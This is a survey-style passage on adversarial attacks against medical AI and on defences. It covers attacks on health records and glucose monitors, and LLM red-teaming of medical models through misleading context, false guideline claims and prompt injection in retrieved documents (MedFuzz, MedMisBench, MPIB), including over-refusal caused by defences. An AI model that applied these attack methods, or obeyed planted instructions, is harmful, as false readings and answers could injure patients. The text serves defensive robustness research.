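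*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack on models that read a patient's history over time. It targets the few entries that most affect the prediction and is designed to make the changes hard to detect. LAVA reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08 (a perfect model scores 1).

Unlike LAVA, *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) is a black-box attack, so it doesn't need the model's gradients. It targets models that use insurance claims to predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia. The heart failure patients had an average of 39 visits with about four diagnosis codes each, drawn from 8,692 different codes. An attacker who could put any code in any position would have about 1.4 million single-code changes to choose from for an average patient.

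MedAttacker narrows the search as follows:

1. Add the visits one at a time and record how much each changes the predicted risk.
2. Remove each code in turn and record how much that changes the risk.
3. Pick a visit and then a code at random, favouring those with the largest effect.
4. Try up to 10 replacement codes from the same diagnostic category and keep the one that changes the prediction most.
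5. Repeat until the prediction flips or the attacker has used up the allowed changes, then adjust the odds in step 3 and try again.

With five changes across at most 20 visits, the attack flipped correct predictions for 11.8% of all test patients in the heart failure data, 14.6% in the kidney data and 15.3% in the dementia data, averaged over three models. The highest rate for a single model was 26.8%. Random swaps flipped about 1%.

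These rates are far below the near-total failures of undefended scan models, but this attack was also much more restricted, with only five code swaps and no gradients. LAVA, which uses gradients, did only slightly better on two of the three diseases and did worse on dementia. The records may be harder to attack than images, or both searches may have missed many damaging edits.

One of Ye and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to define a harmless edit. Swapping three diagnosis codes lowered a patient's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33, and the model then predicted no heart failure. The attack replaced low back pain with a neck condition, and chronic airway obstruction with chronic bronchitis. It also replaced alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission at the second visit, although the third and fourth visits still listed alcohol abuse.

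Each replacement came from the right category, but the altered history describes a somewhat different patient. The label correctly records what later happened to the real patient, but a doctor who read the altered history might reasonably estimate a different risk. Checking codes one by one also doesn't test whether the sequence makes sense.

Ye and colleagues recommend restricting access to records and using transformers, but they did not train a model on the altered records. They favor transformers because the one they tested was the hardest model to attack on heart failure and dementia. The evidence for transformers is mixed, though, because on kidney disease the attack succeeded more often against the transformer than against an older recurrent network (12.9% versus 8.8%).

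Attacks on records are also useful when there is no attacker. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) used them to search for the measurements where an error would most affect a prediction, so that staff could take extra care with those measurements. *SurvAttack* (2024) proposes a similar use for survival models, which estimate the time until an event such as death.

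### Training on valid records

The best evidence on adversarial training for tables of patient data comes from *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). One of its five tasks was to predict whether intensive care patients would survive. The data covered 91,713 patients, 8.6% of whom died, with 186 values per patient and about 30 rules linking those values.

The test combined two attacks. In both, the attacker tried to make the model predict survival for patients who had died. The first attack was a version of PGD that penalizes broken rules and repairs the record as it runs. The second was a genetic algorithm, which creates many altered records, keeps the best and recombines them over 100 generations. A record that still broke a rule counted as a failed attack.

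The table gives the percentage of these patients that each network flagged. Simonetto and colleagues label this "accuracy", but the figures match the sensitivity in their detailed results.

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 77.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 66.6 |
| TabTransformer | 75.5 | 45.9 | 77.3 | 65.1 |
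| VIME | 72.3 | 50.3 | 72.1 | 52.1 |
| STG | 77.7 | 50.3 | 62.6 | 45.2 |
| TabNet | 79.8 | 5.3 | 98.4 | 58.4 |

Adversarial training worked most clearly on TabTransformer, where it recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack and lowered overall accuracy on unaltered records only from 81.0% to 79.4%. RLN gained less, and VIME hardly changed. STG became less accurate both with and without an attack, although Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training helped in every case.

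TabNet's jump from 5.3% to 58.4% is probably misleading. A network that predicts death for almost everyone will flag almost every patient who dies, and the 98.4% figure is consistent with that. Adversarial training had a similar effect on TabNet in the benchmark's phishing task, where it detected 99.4% of malicious addresses but its overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 70.0%. Tests that attack only one class should therefore also report the number of false alarms.

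Simonetto and colleagues also ran attacks that ignored the rules. Among networks with ordinary training, robustness to those attacks was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed the rules. A developer who used a pixel-style test to pick the most robust network could therefore pick the wrong one.

### How URET searches

URET, the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit from IBM Research, searches for adversarial examples through a network of possible inputs, where each point is a version of the record and each link is one permitted edit. The user lists the permitted edits and supplies functions that keep related fields consistent. For example, if one field is the sum of two others, a function recalculates it after every edit.

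URET's simplest search tries every permitted edit and scores each result by the model's loss. It keeps the best few and tries a second edit on each, a method called beam search. The search needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees, which PGD can't attack directly. Trying every edit is slow, so URET can instead use a lookup table or a trained model to estimate which edits are promising.

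Eykholt and colleagues used the toolkit to test whether realistic examples make better training material. Their classifier separated ordinary web domain names from ones generated by malware, and the attack had to produce real domain names.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered names | Accuracy, altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 19% |
| PGD on the model's inputs | 82% | 29% |
| Real altered names from URET | 92% | 45% |

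PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and gave less protection, presumably because it involved training the model to handle inputs that no domain name could produce. The task is not medical, and 45% is still poor, but the comparison isolates the effect of realism better than most of the medical studies do.

### A false glucose reading

People with type 1 diabetes often wear a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor that reports their blood glucose every few minutes. An app can send the readings to a model that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, then use the forecast to suggest an insulin dose. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, simulated an attacker who intercepts the Bluetooth link between the sensor and the app to raise the readings. If the patient's glucose is really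 normal or low, the extra insulin could be fatal.

The attacker could see meals, insulin doses and other entries on the phone but could change only the sensor readings. Elnawawy and colleagues gave URET two ranges for the false readings. During fasting, the range was 125 to 499 mg/dL, because glucose above 125 counts as high. After a meal, the lower limit was 180. The upper limit was the highest value in OhioT1DM, the public dataset they used. They also linked each reading to its "missing" flag so that the model wouldn't treat a gap as a glucose level of zero.

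This attack can work even if the patient notices the reading change from 95 to 190 mg/dL, because 190 is ordinary for someone with diabetes and the patient may have no reason to doubt it. But the ranges apply to each reading separately, so they would allow a jump of 95 mg/dL between two readings five minutes apart, although glucose doesn't normally rise nearly that fast. A limit on the rate of change would make the feasible set more realistic.

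Elnawawy and colleagues attacked forecasting models for six patients. They used a published neural network because manufacturers keep their own models confidential. The table gives the share of readings for which the attack produced a false diagnosis of high glucose, for the least and most vulnerable patient in each case.

| True glucose | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4% to 100% | 44.2% to 97.9% |
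| Low | 72.4% to 100% | 28.0% to 100% |

They know of no real attack on such a system.

As with the tumours inserted into CT scans, adversarial training could do harm here, because a forecasting model that learned to predict "normal" when the sensor reports 190 might miss real high glucose. A detector avoids this problem because it only checks whether the reading fits the system's other data, such as earlier readings, meals and insulin. If it raises an alarm, the patient can repeat the measurement.

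### ROAST trains the detector

A detector of this kind learns what ordinary data look like and flags whatever lies too far away. Patients differ, which makes "ordinary" hard to define. A detector trained on all 12 people in the full OhioT1DM dataset missed many false readings for one patient whose glucose often exceeded 130 mg/dL without any attack. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, therefore train the detector only on patients whom the attack affects least:

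1. Attack the prediction model using each patient's data.
2. Score the impact at each moment, and build a profile of the scores over time.
3. Group patients with similar profiles into two clusters, and label the one with the lower typical impact "less vulnerable".
4. Train the detector on the unaltered data of the less vulnerable patients, mixed with an equal amount of adversarial data made from the same patients.

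The impact score is $R(t) = S\,(\hat{x}_t - x_t)^2$, where $x_t$ is the true reading, $\hat{x}_t$ is the false reading and $S$ is a weight from a regression model. Raising a reading from 90 to 190 therefore gives a score four times as high as raising it from 140 to 190. Each experiment altered only one measurement, so $S$ was the same for every patient and had no effect on the grouping.

This score measures how far the attacker moved the reading, not how much harm the resulting forecast could do. An earlier version of the method, in *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), multiplied the change in the forecast by a severity weight. Mistaking low glucose for high had a weight of 64, and mistaking normal glucose for low had a weight of 2. The researchers chose these weights without access to specialists.

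ROAST differs from usual adversarial training because its adversarial data come from attacks on the predictor, not on the detector being trained. The predictor doesn't change, so a false reading that gets past the detector is as likely to fool the predictor as before.

### How much ROAST improves detection

Elnawawy and colleagues tested ROAST on forecasting glucose in OhioT1DM, predicting death in MIMIC (a large collection of hospital records), and predicting sepsis in data from a PhysioNet challenge. The main comparison used three detectors. kNN measures how far a reading is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. One-Class SVM draws a boundary around the training data, and MAD-GAN uses a generative network to learn how several signals vary together.

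Training detectors on the less vulnerable patients raised recall, the share of altered inputs that a detector catches, by an average of 16.2% under URET's black-box attack and 3.93% under white-box FGSM, compared with training on unaltered data from all patients. These are relative gains, so a recall of 0.50 would rise to about 0.58 under URET. Recall was also higher than with training on the more vulnerable patients, a random group of the same size, or all patients with adversarial data added, so the choice of patients seems to matter in itself.

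The 16.2% gain is an average over nine combinations of dataset and detector. One of them, One-Class SVM on MIMIC, improved by 89.8%, and without it the average gain is about 7%. The attack behind the 89.8% gain was also easy to catch, because the false pacemaker rates in MIMIC ran from 150 to 200 beats per minute, while the highest real rate in the dataset was 130. A fixed alarm just above 130 would have caught all of them with no false alarms on that data.

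ROAST did not improve MAD-GAN's recall on OhioT1DM or MIMIC, where it was already the highest. The main benefit for MAD-GAN was faster training, which took 422 seconds instead of 1,732 on OhioT1DM. But simulating the attacks took about 1,526 seconds per patient, or roughly five hours for all 12, so a developer would have to retrain the detector about 14 times to save as much time as the simulation took.

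Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, mostly held steady, but kNN's fell from 0.60 to 0.39 under FGSM. One-Class SVM's precision stayed at 0.54, so nearly half of its alarms were false. In daily use, attacks would be rare or absent, so almost all of its alarms would be false.

For two of the three detectors, the comparison also favors ROAST on precision, because the baseline is easy to match. Elnawawy and colleagues configured kNN and One-Class SVM for training data that was half abnormal. That fits ROAST's half-adversarial mixture, but they kept the setting when they trained these two detectors only on unaltered data. With that setting, kNN flags about half of ordinary readings similar to those in training, or about 140 false alarms a day from a sensor that reports every five minutes.

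In all these tests, the attacker didn't know the detector existed and tried to fool only the predictor. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack, which would try to fool both, could lower the detector's recall.

### The patients left out of training

ROAST excludes 9 of the 12 patients in OhioT1DM, 93% of those in MIMIC and 72% of those in the PhysioNet data. Only three people remain in the glucose training set, so adding a few more could easily change the grouping. The attack also changes the excluded patients' readings the most, so weaker protection for them would be a serious fault in a detector.

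Elnawawy and colleagues found that, on average, leaving patients out of training did not make the detectors miss more attacks on them. They measured recall separately for more and less vulnerable patients, averaging over three datasets, four attacks and five detectors. For the more vulnerable patients, recall rose from 0.65 with ordinary training on everyone to 0.71 with ROAST. For the less vulnerable patients, it was 0.72 with ROAST.

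An average over 60 combinations can hide a dataset or detector where the excluded patients did worse, and the check covers only missed attacks. The excluded patients may also get more false alarms. In OhioT1DM, the less vulnerable group included the two people with the highest share of normal glucose readings. A detector trained mostly on people with well-controlled glucose may flag a genuine high reading as an attack, and Elnawawy and colleagues attribute kNN's loss of precision on this dataset to false alarms for the excluded patients. Before using such a detector, a developer would need to report both recall and false alarms for each group, because people whose glucose is often too high face the greatest risk when a true reading is flagged.

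## Can medical language models be trained against misleading text?

Developers have trained small medical language models to cope with typing errors and swapped synonyms, with good results. False claims and planted instructions are harder to train against. They still mislead models released in 2026, and most research on them measures the problem without retraining the models.

### Why text needs different attacks

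An attacker can raise a pixel from 120 to 121, but there is no word a tiny step away from "fever". A language model does turn each word fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient attack can move those numbers:

$$X_{\text{adv}} = X + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_X L(f_\theta(X), y).$$

Here $X$ holds the embeddings of the whole text, and $\varepsilon$ is the length of the step. *Named entity recognition for Chinese based on global pointer and adversarial training* uses this method to reduce overfitting. But the altered embeddings usually match no real word, so nobody could type the result. *HAT4RD*, which applies adversarial training to rumour detection, describes earlier gradient-based attempts that produced invalid characters or word sequences.

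A realistic attack tests actual edits to the text, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word, and keeps the ones that most reduce the model's accuracy. The number of edits is a poor measure of how much they change the meaning. Adding one letter to "mg" gives "mcg" and makes a dose a thousand times smaller, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact.

Different changes also call for different responses from the model:

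| Change to the text | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "Dyspnoea" typed as "dypsnoea" | Give the same answer |
| Confusable drug name | Hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, typed instead of hydroxyzine, which treats itching | Ask which drug the writer meant |
| Irrelevant detail | The patient's income | Give the same answer |
| False evidence | An invented guideline that raises a dose limit | Keep the answer and question the guideline |
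| Planted instruction | A retrieved document with orders addressed to the model | Ignore the orders |

Unlike the other errors, a confused drug name makes the text describe a different drug. If a model learned to give the original answer anyway, that answer would be based on a guess about what the writer meant.

### Training BERT models on altered sentences

Moradi and Samwald (2021) ran the first broad test of adversarial training on biomedical text, in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*. They used four versions of BERT, a type of language model that is tiny by current standards. One of them, BioBERT, has 110 million weights. After fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, these models sort sentences into categories or score them rather than chat.

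Four attack programs altered the text, some by misspelling the words that most affected the model's answer and others by replacing words with near-synonyms. Moradi and Samwald then fine-tuned the models again on a mixture of original and altered training sentences. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last two columns are for training on both misspellings and synonyms.

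| Task | Training examples | Loss from misspellings | Loss from synonyms | Gain on altered text after training | Gain on unaltered text after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between disease and treatment | 2,919 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 11,232 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 675 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Role of a sentence in an abstract | 190,000 | 25.2 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
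| Research questions | 8,000 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

Adversarial training recovered about two thirds of the drop in scores on altered text. It also improved scores on unaltered text, whereas it usually lowers the accuracy of image models. The altered sentences probably served as extra training data, since scores improved most on the smallest dataset and least on the largest. A comparison with training on random typos and synonyms would show how much the adversarial search added.

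Training on misspellings alone raised the average score on all altered text by about 11.5 points. Half of that text contained synonyms instead of misspellings. If the training had not helped with synonyms, scores on misspelled text would have had to rise by about 23 points, which is more than the misspellings had lowered them. The training must therefore have improved scores on text with synonyms too.

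It is less clear how well these models would resist a new attack. Moradi and Samwald don't make clear whether they rebuilt the test attacks against the retrained models. If they reused the old attacks, the gains would look larger than they are.

Some altered sentences may also have had the wrong label. In one published example, the task was to determine whether an ECG finding and a heart scan implied that the patient had "an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. The attack changed "acute" to "severe" but kept the label "entailment". The model predicted "neutral". That prediction was arguably right, because "acute" refers to how suddenly an illness begins, and the findings don't establish that the heart attack was severe.

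Wrong labels can cancel the benefit of adversarial training. *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation* trained classifiers on examples from TextFooler, one of the synonym attacks that Moradi and Samwald used, and the classifiers got worse. The paper attributes this mainly to the attack changing some examples so much that their original labels were no longer correct.

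### How MedFuzz rewrites an exam question

Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, handle most typing errors well, so researchers now test them with misleading content. Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, used one language model to attack another. The questions came from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam. For each question that the target model answers correctly, the attack works as follows:

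1. The attacker, GPT-4, sees the question and the correct answer. It adds details about the patient that should tempt the target towards a wrong answer without changing the right one.
2. The target answers the new version, explains its reasoning and states its confidence in each option.
3. If the answer is still correct, the attacker studies the explanation and the confidence scores, works out why the attempt failed and tries again.
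4. The attack stops when the target gets the question wrong or after five attempts.

The confidence scores do the job of a gradient, because they show which details moved the target closer to a mistake.

One question described a six-year-old boy with jaundice, bone pain and curved red blood cells, and the target correctly chose sickle cell disease. The attacker added that the family was poor and used herbal remedies, that the parents came from a region where haemoglobin C (another inherited blood condition) is common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. The target switched to haemoglobin C. Poverty and herbal remedies are irrelevant, but the family history is real evidence about inherited blood disease. Ness and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the wrong answers more likely, but still consider the original diagnosis correct.

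A model might also change its answer just because the question is longer or worded differently. To check for this, Ness and colleagues generated control versions with harmless details in the same sentence structure. They then computed

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,|\hat p_i - \hat p_0| \ge |\hat p_a - \hat p_0|\,\big],$$

where $\hat p_0$, $\hat p_a$ and $\hat p_i$ are the target's probabilities of answering correctly on the original question, the attacked question and control $i$. The result is the share of the $M$ controls that moved the model at least as much as the attack did. None of the 30 controls for the sickle-cell question did so. For the other cases they tested, the share ranged from 10% to 63%, so some apparently successful attacks may have owed little to their content.

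After five attack attempts per question, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored about as well as people taking the exam. But the models' explanations were a poor guide to what had gone wrong. When an attack changed the answer of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the explanation mentioned none of the added details 10% to 20% of the time.

### Misleading context after a correct answer

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, had each model answer 1,273 MedQA questions and then sent a follow-up message. Some messages suggested a wrong answer, for instance by reporting that a senior clinician preferred it. Others contained background information. For the two most damaging kinds of message, GPT-4.1 wrote a passage favouring a plausible wrong answer, under instructions to keep it medically accurate and not to contradict the right answer.

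The models tested were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and two sizes of MedGemma, Google's open medical model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | First answer | After a suggested wrong answer | After misleading context, average | After misleading context, worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 61.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 87.0 | 50.1 | 32.5 |
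| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 45.6 | 13.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 20.7 |

On average, the four kinds of context cut each model's accuracy by 33% to 50% of its starting value. Claude Sonnet 4's lowest score, 13.5%, is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the passages led it to a particular wrong answer. Simply asking the models to reconsider barely changed the accuracy of four of them and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 7%.

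Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading text much better in the first question than in a follow-up. But they didn't test the follow-up passages in the first question, so the difference may come from the text's timing, its content, or both.

### False claims and models from 2026

More recent results suggest that the content matters a great deal. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) put a single false claim in the first message, next to the question. They tested 11 model configurations (some are the same model with different amounts of reasoning) on 10,932 questions, and average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%.

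The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in February or March 2026 and since followed by newer models from the same companies. With medium reasoning, false claims led GPT-5.4 to abandon 36.1% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to abandon 39.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning scored highest without false claims, at 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its correct answers when they were added. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly harder to mislead but made Gemini easier to mislead.

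The apparent source of a claim had a large effect. Across all the models, claims presented as the patient's own belief overturned 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 69.5% for claims presented as a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure. Invented exceptions, such as a made-up reason not to give a drug, were the most damaging type of content.

Some of these changed answers may have been reasonable. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked 89 of the benchmark's items and found the original answer still correct in only 84.3%.

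Adding true information to the false claims helped a lot. When the message contained a false statement for every wrong option and a true one for the right option, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, found a similar pattern with documents retrieved to help models answer health questions. Misleading documents made the answers substantially worse, but much less so when helpful documents accompanied them. The models also resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this is because of the models' safety training. If so, training helps but may not carry over well to other topics.

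### Instructions planted in prompts and documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open models with instructions planted in either the user's message or a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update. Another language model rated the possible harm of each response from 0 to 4.

Without a defence, instructions planted in the user's message led to seriously harmful responses (3 or 4 on the scale) 64% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. For instructions planted in documents, the range was 2% to 64%. These rates are rough because the published totals imply only about 130 attacked items per model and defence. Most of the benchmark's 9,697 items are harmless or borderline. The rating model also gave unusable output for about 27% of responses, and Lee and colleagues counted all of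 those as harmful.

The four defences tested were all prompts or filters, which leave the model's weights unchanged. Filtering the user's message lowered Llama 3.1 70B's rate of serious harm from 86.6% to 68.7%. No combination of model and defence had a rate below 50.7% when the instructions were in the user's message.

### Everyday changes in wording

Ordinary rewording does much less damage. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five old models, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, on 100 exam questions reworded by replacing medical terms with synonyms or rearranging sentences. Alkaeed concludes that models often fail when sentence structure changes, but the share of valid responses fell by only about 5 to 6 points, from 98–99% to 93–95%. A valid response isn't necessarily a correct diagnosis, so these figures are weak evidence about medical accuracy.

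Alkaeed's study and *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) both use software to score how similar two texts are. *CLINIC* covers 15 languages and includes misspelled medical terms, confusing abbreviations and irrelevant but plausible details. In one of its tests, the text mentions a risk factor and the question then rules it out. The models' answers changed more in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Nepali, than in English or French. Similarity is a crude measure for this purpose because, as Alkaeed points out, it can miss a negation. For example, the software may score "give insulin" and "do not give insulin" as similar.

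### Experiments that retrain larger models

None of these tests of large language models involved retraining, and Manczak and colleagues mention adversarial training on conversations only as future work. Two other studies retrained models on misleading requests or text.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, asked five models to write misinformation based on a false distinction between equivalent drugs. For example, a request might ask for a warning to switch from a brand-name painkiller to its generic version for safety, although both contain the same drug. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the request as illogical. Better prompts and fine-tuning on illogical requests brought the rejection rate close to 100%.

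The study also tested fine-tuned models on kinds of request absent from the training data, which makes it the most relevant evidence on whether such training generalises. The task is narrow, though. The model can detect the contradiction using knowledge it already has, but it may have no way to check an invented guideline.

In the second study, *Research on Security Enhancement Methods*, Hu (2026) built a medical agent, a language model combined with tools. The agent retrieves evidence, checks its answers against a database of medical facts and can refuse to answer. Its training includes a term that penalises differences between its answers to clean and altered inputs, as the second term of TRADES does. Hu tested it on reworded text, planted instructions, confusable drug names and false evidence.

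| Agent | Accuracy | Successful attacks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 76.6% | 42.1% | 6.2% |
| With adversarial training | 86.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |
| Hu's full system | 92.3% | 8.7% | 12.3% |

These results are weak evidence for adversarial training. Hu trained and tested the system on the same four kinds of attack, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a new one. Hu also removed four other parts of the system one at a time to measure what each contributes, but did not do this for the adversarial training. The agent with adversarial training took 231 milliseconds to answer, compared with 128 for the language model alone. Adversarial training doesn't itself slow a model's answers, so the two probably differed in other ways.

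The description of the data also contains an error. Hu reports 10,000 samples, but the split of 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,000 for testing adds up to 9,500. Hu doesn't account for the other 500 or name the underlying language model, which would make the result hard to reproduce.

A more convincing experiment would train a model on some kinds of misleading text, such as false claims attributed to patients and colleagues, and test it on others, such as forged guidelines. MedFuzz could supply new attacks during training, but this would take a lot of computation. Testing one model on 1,181 questions, with five runs of up to five attempts each, can already take almost 30,000 attempts, and a clinician would still have to check that the correct answers hadn't changed.

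### What a model can lose by learning to distrust text

A model that ignored everything after the original question would get a perfect robustness score on most of these tests. It would also be dangerous, because it would miss a penicillin allergy that a patient mentioned in the second message. Training data should therefore include true additions that should change the answer, written in the same style as the false ones.

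*MedMisBench* suggests that a model that ignored added text would lose useful information. On its difficult specialist questions, the models' accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.3% when the added text included both true and false statements, so the true ones were helping.

Forged guidelines are particularly hard to train against because a genuine update can also contradict what the model has learned. Hospitals give models retrieved documents because medical advice changes after training ends. Training a model to reject every unfamiliar exception to a rule might make it miss a real reason not to give a drug, just as training an image model to ignore inserted tumours might make it miss real ones. Checking where a document came from is safer than relying on the model to judge it by its content.

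Planted instructions should be easier to train against, because there is no good reason for a retrieved document to contain orders for the model. The distinction between planted and legitimate instructions still isn't perfectly clear, since clinical guidelines consist largely of instructions for patient care.

Defences can also make models refuse harmless questions. Lee and colleagues found that their combined defence raised Meditron-70B's refusals of such questions from 16.0% to 33.6%, while Qwen-2.5-72B's rose only from 3.1% to 3.8%. Their defences were prompts and filters, but fine-tuning a model to reject bad requests carries a similar risk. Hu's system refused twice as often as the language model alone, but Hu doesn't report how many refusals were justified.

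### Who can retrain the model

A hospital needs access to a model's weights to retrain it itself. It could download and fine-tune an open model such as MedGemma if it had enough computing power, suitable examples and staff to check the result. Many hospitals instead send text to a commercial model on a supplier's servers. Some suppliers let customers fine-tune these models, but the supplier still controls the underlying version and can withdraw it. If the supplier doesn't allow fine-tuning, only the supplier can retrain the model, and whether it must do so depends on contracts and regulation.

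The hospital can still add warnings or web search to the model. On 600 *MedMisBench* questions, a warning that the added medical text might be false reduced the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points, which left many errors. Web search did more for a strong model. On the benchmark's hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 81.5% of its correct answers without search and 16.1% with it. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still abandoned 40.7% with search.

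Testing doesn't require the weights either, because an attack like MedFuzz uses only the model's replies. A hospital could collect misleading notes and documents from its own work, have clinicians confirm the right responses, and run the same tests whenever the supplier changes the model. It could send the failures to the supplier for retraining, but should keep some private. Otherwise the supplier might train on the whole test, and a better score would no longer show that the model handles new cases.

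## Does the protection hold against attacks and data not seen in training?

Adversarial training lowers a model's worst-case loss over one feasible set of input changes, using data from one group of patients. The protection usually holds against new attacks that search the same set. It is much less reliable against other kinds of changes, on data from new scanners, or for patients who differ from those in the training data.

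### A new search or a new set of changes

With a budget of 8/255, Dong and colleagues' PGD-trained retinopathy classifier scored 43.3% under PGD, 42.5% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 43.8% under the gradient-free Square Attack. The scores are close because all three attacks search the same small region around each image, which PGD training had already covered fairly well.

Changing the feasible set makes far more difference. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined three kinds of attack on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The first could change every value by up to 4 brightness levels. The second could make changes totalling up to 2,000 levels across the image, enough to change ten values by 200 levels each. The third could shift the image by up to 3 pixels and rotate it by up to 30 degrees.

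A model trained only against the first attack was 71.0% accurate against it. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between the first and second attacks for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between the first and third.

### Why one kind of robustness can rule out another

Tramèr and Boneh explain the conflict with a simple mathematical model. For example, a scan might have one strong sign of disease, recorded as a value that is usually +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, and 10,000 faint signs spread across the tissue. Each faint sign averages +0.02 in sick patients and −0.02 in healthy ones, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single faint sign is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages +200 in sick patients and −200 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 100, so whether the sum is positive or negative gives the right answer about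 98% of the time.

An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.04 can reverse all the faint signs, but can only lower the strong sign from 1 to 0.96. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 across all values can reverse the strong sign, but can only lower the sum of the faint signs from 200 to 198. A model that relies on the strong sign therefore resists only the first attack, and a model that relies on the faint signs resists only the second. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this data can average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which a model could score by always giving the same answer.

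The conflict is milder for real images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Tramèr and Boneh ran two attacks and trained on whichever did more damage. The resulting model scored 61.1% against an attacker who could choose between small changes everywhere and large changes in a few places. Separate models, each trained and tested on one attack, scored 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single model that did no better than these on either attack could score at most 66.2%. Losing 5 points is reasonable given that accuracy rose from 16.4%. However, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks, and the developer has to know which attacks to include.

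An attacker can also combine the changes. A model trained on both pixel noise and movement scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one, but 56.0% when the attacker could split the budget between them, for example by using half of each. A medical version might be a slight tilt of the patient plus faint noise in the stored file.

### Medical models under unfamiliar attacks

Few medical studies train on one kind of attack and test properly on another. Even the best ECG result came from a model trained and tested on the same smooth attack.

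Lal and colleagues compared training on one kind of altered retinal image with training on a mixture of FGSM, speckle noise and DeepFool. Training on the mixture produced a more robust model, but they attribute this to the larger amount of data. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data. The attacks used in the test were also in the training mixture.

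Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, built an attack that removes fine detail instead of adding noise. It represents an image as a sum of patterns, from coarse to fine, and rebuilds it without the finest ones. They trained a tissue classifier on these images and report encouraging results. But the test set had only 60 images, so each image counts for 1.7 percentage points. They also built their FGSM and PGD attacks on an unrelated dataset, which makes them much weaker than attacks aimed at the retrained model.

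*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test. The attack uses a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic images by removing noise step by step. The attack adds noise to an encoded X-ray, and the diffusion model reconstructs the image, guided by a short text prompt that contains an invented word. The attack adjusts the prompt's numerical representation until a disease classifier mislabels the reconstructed X-ray. The image can therefore change only in ways that the diffusion model can produce.

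The table gives the classifier's AUC for 15 diagnostic labels. The AUC was 0.80 on unaltered X-rays, and 0.5 would be chance. The percentages are the share of adversarial images in training.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training, 50% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
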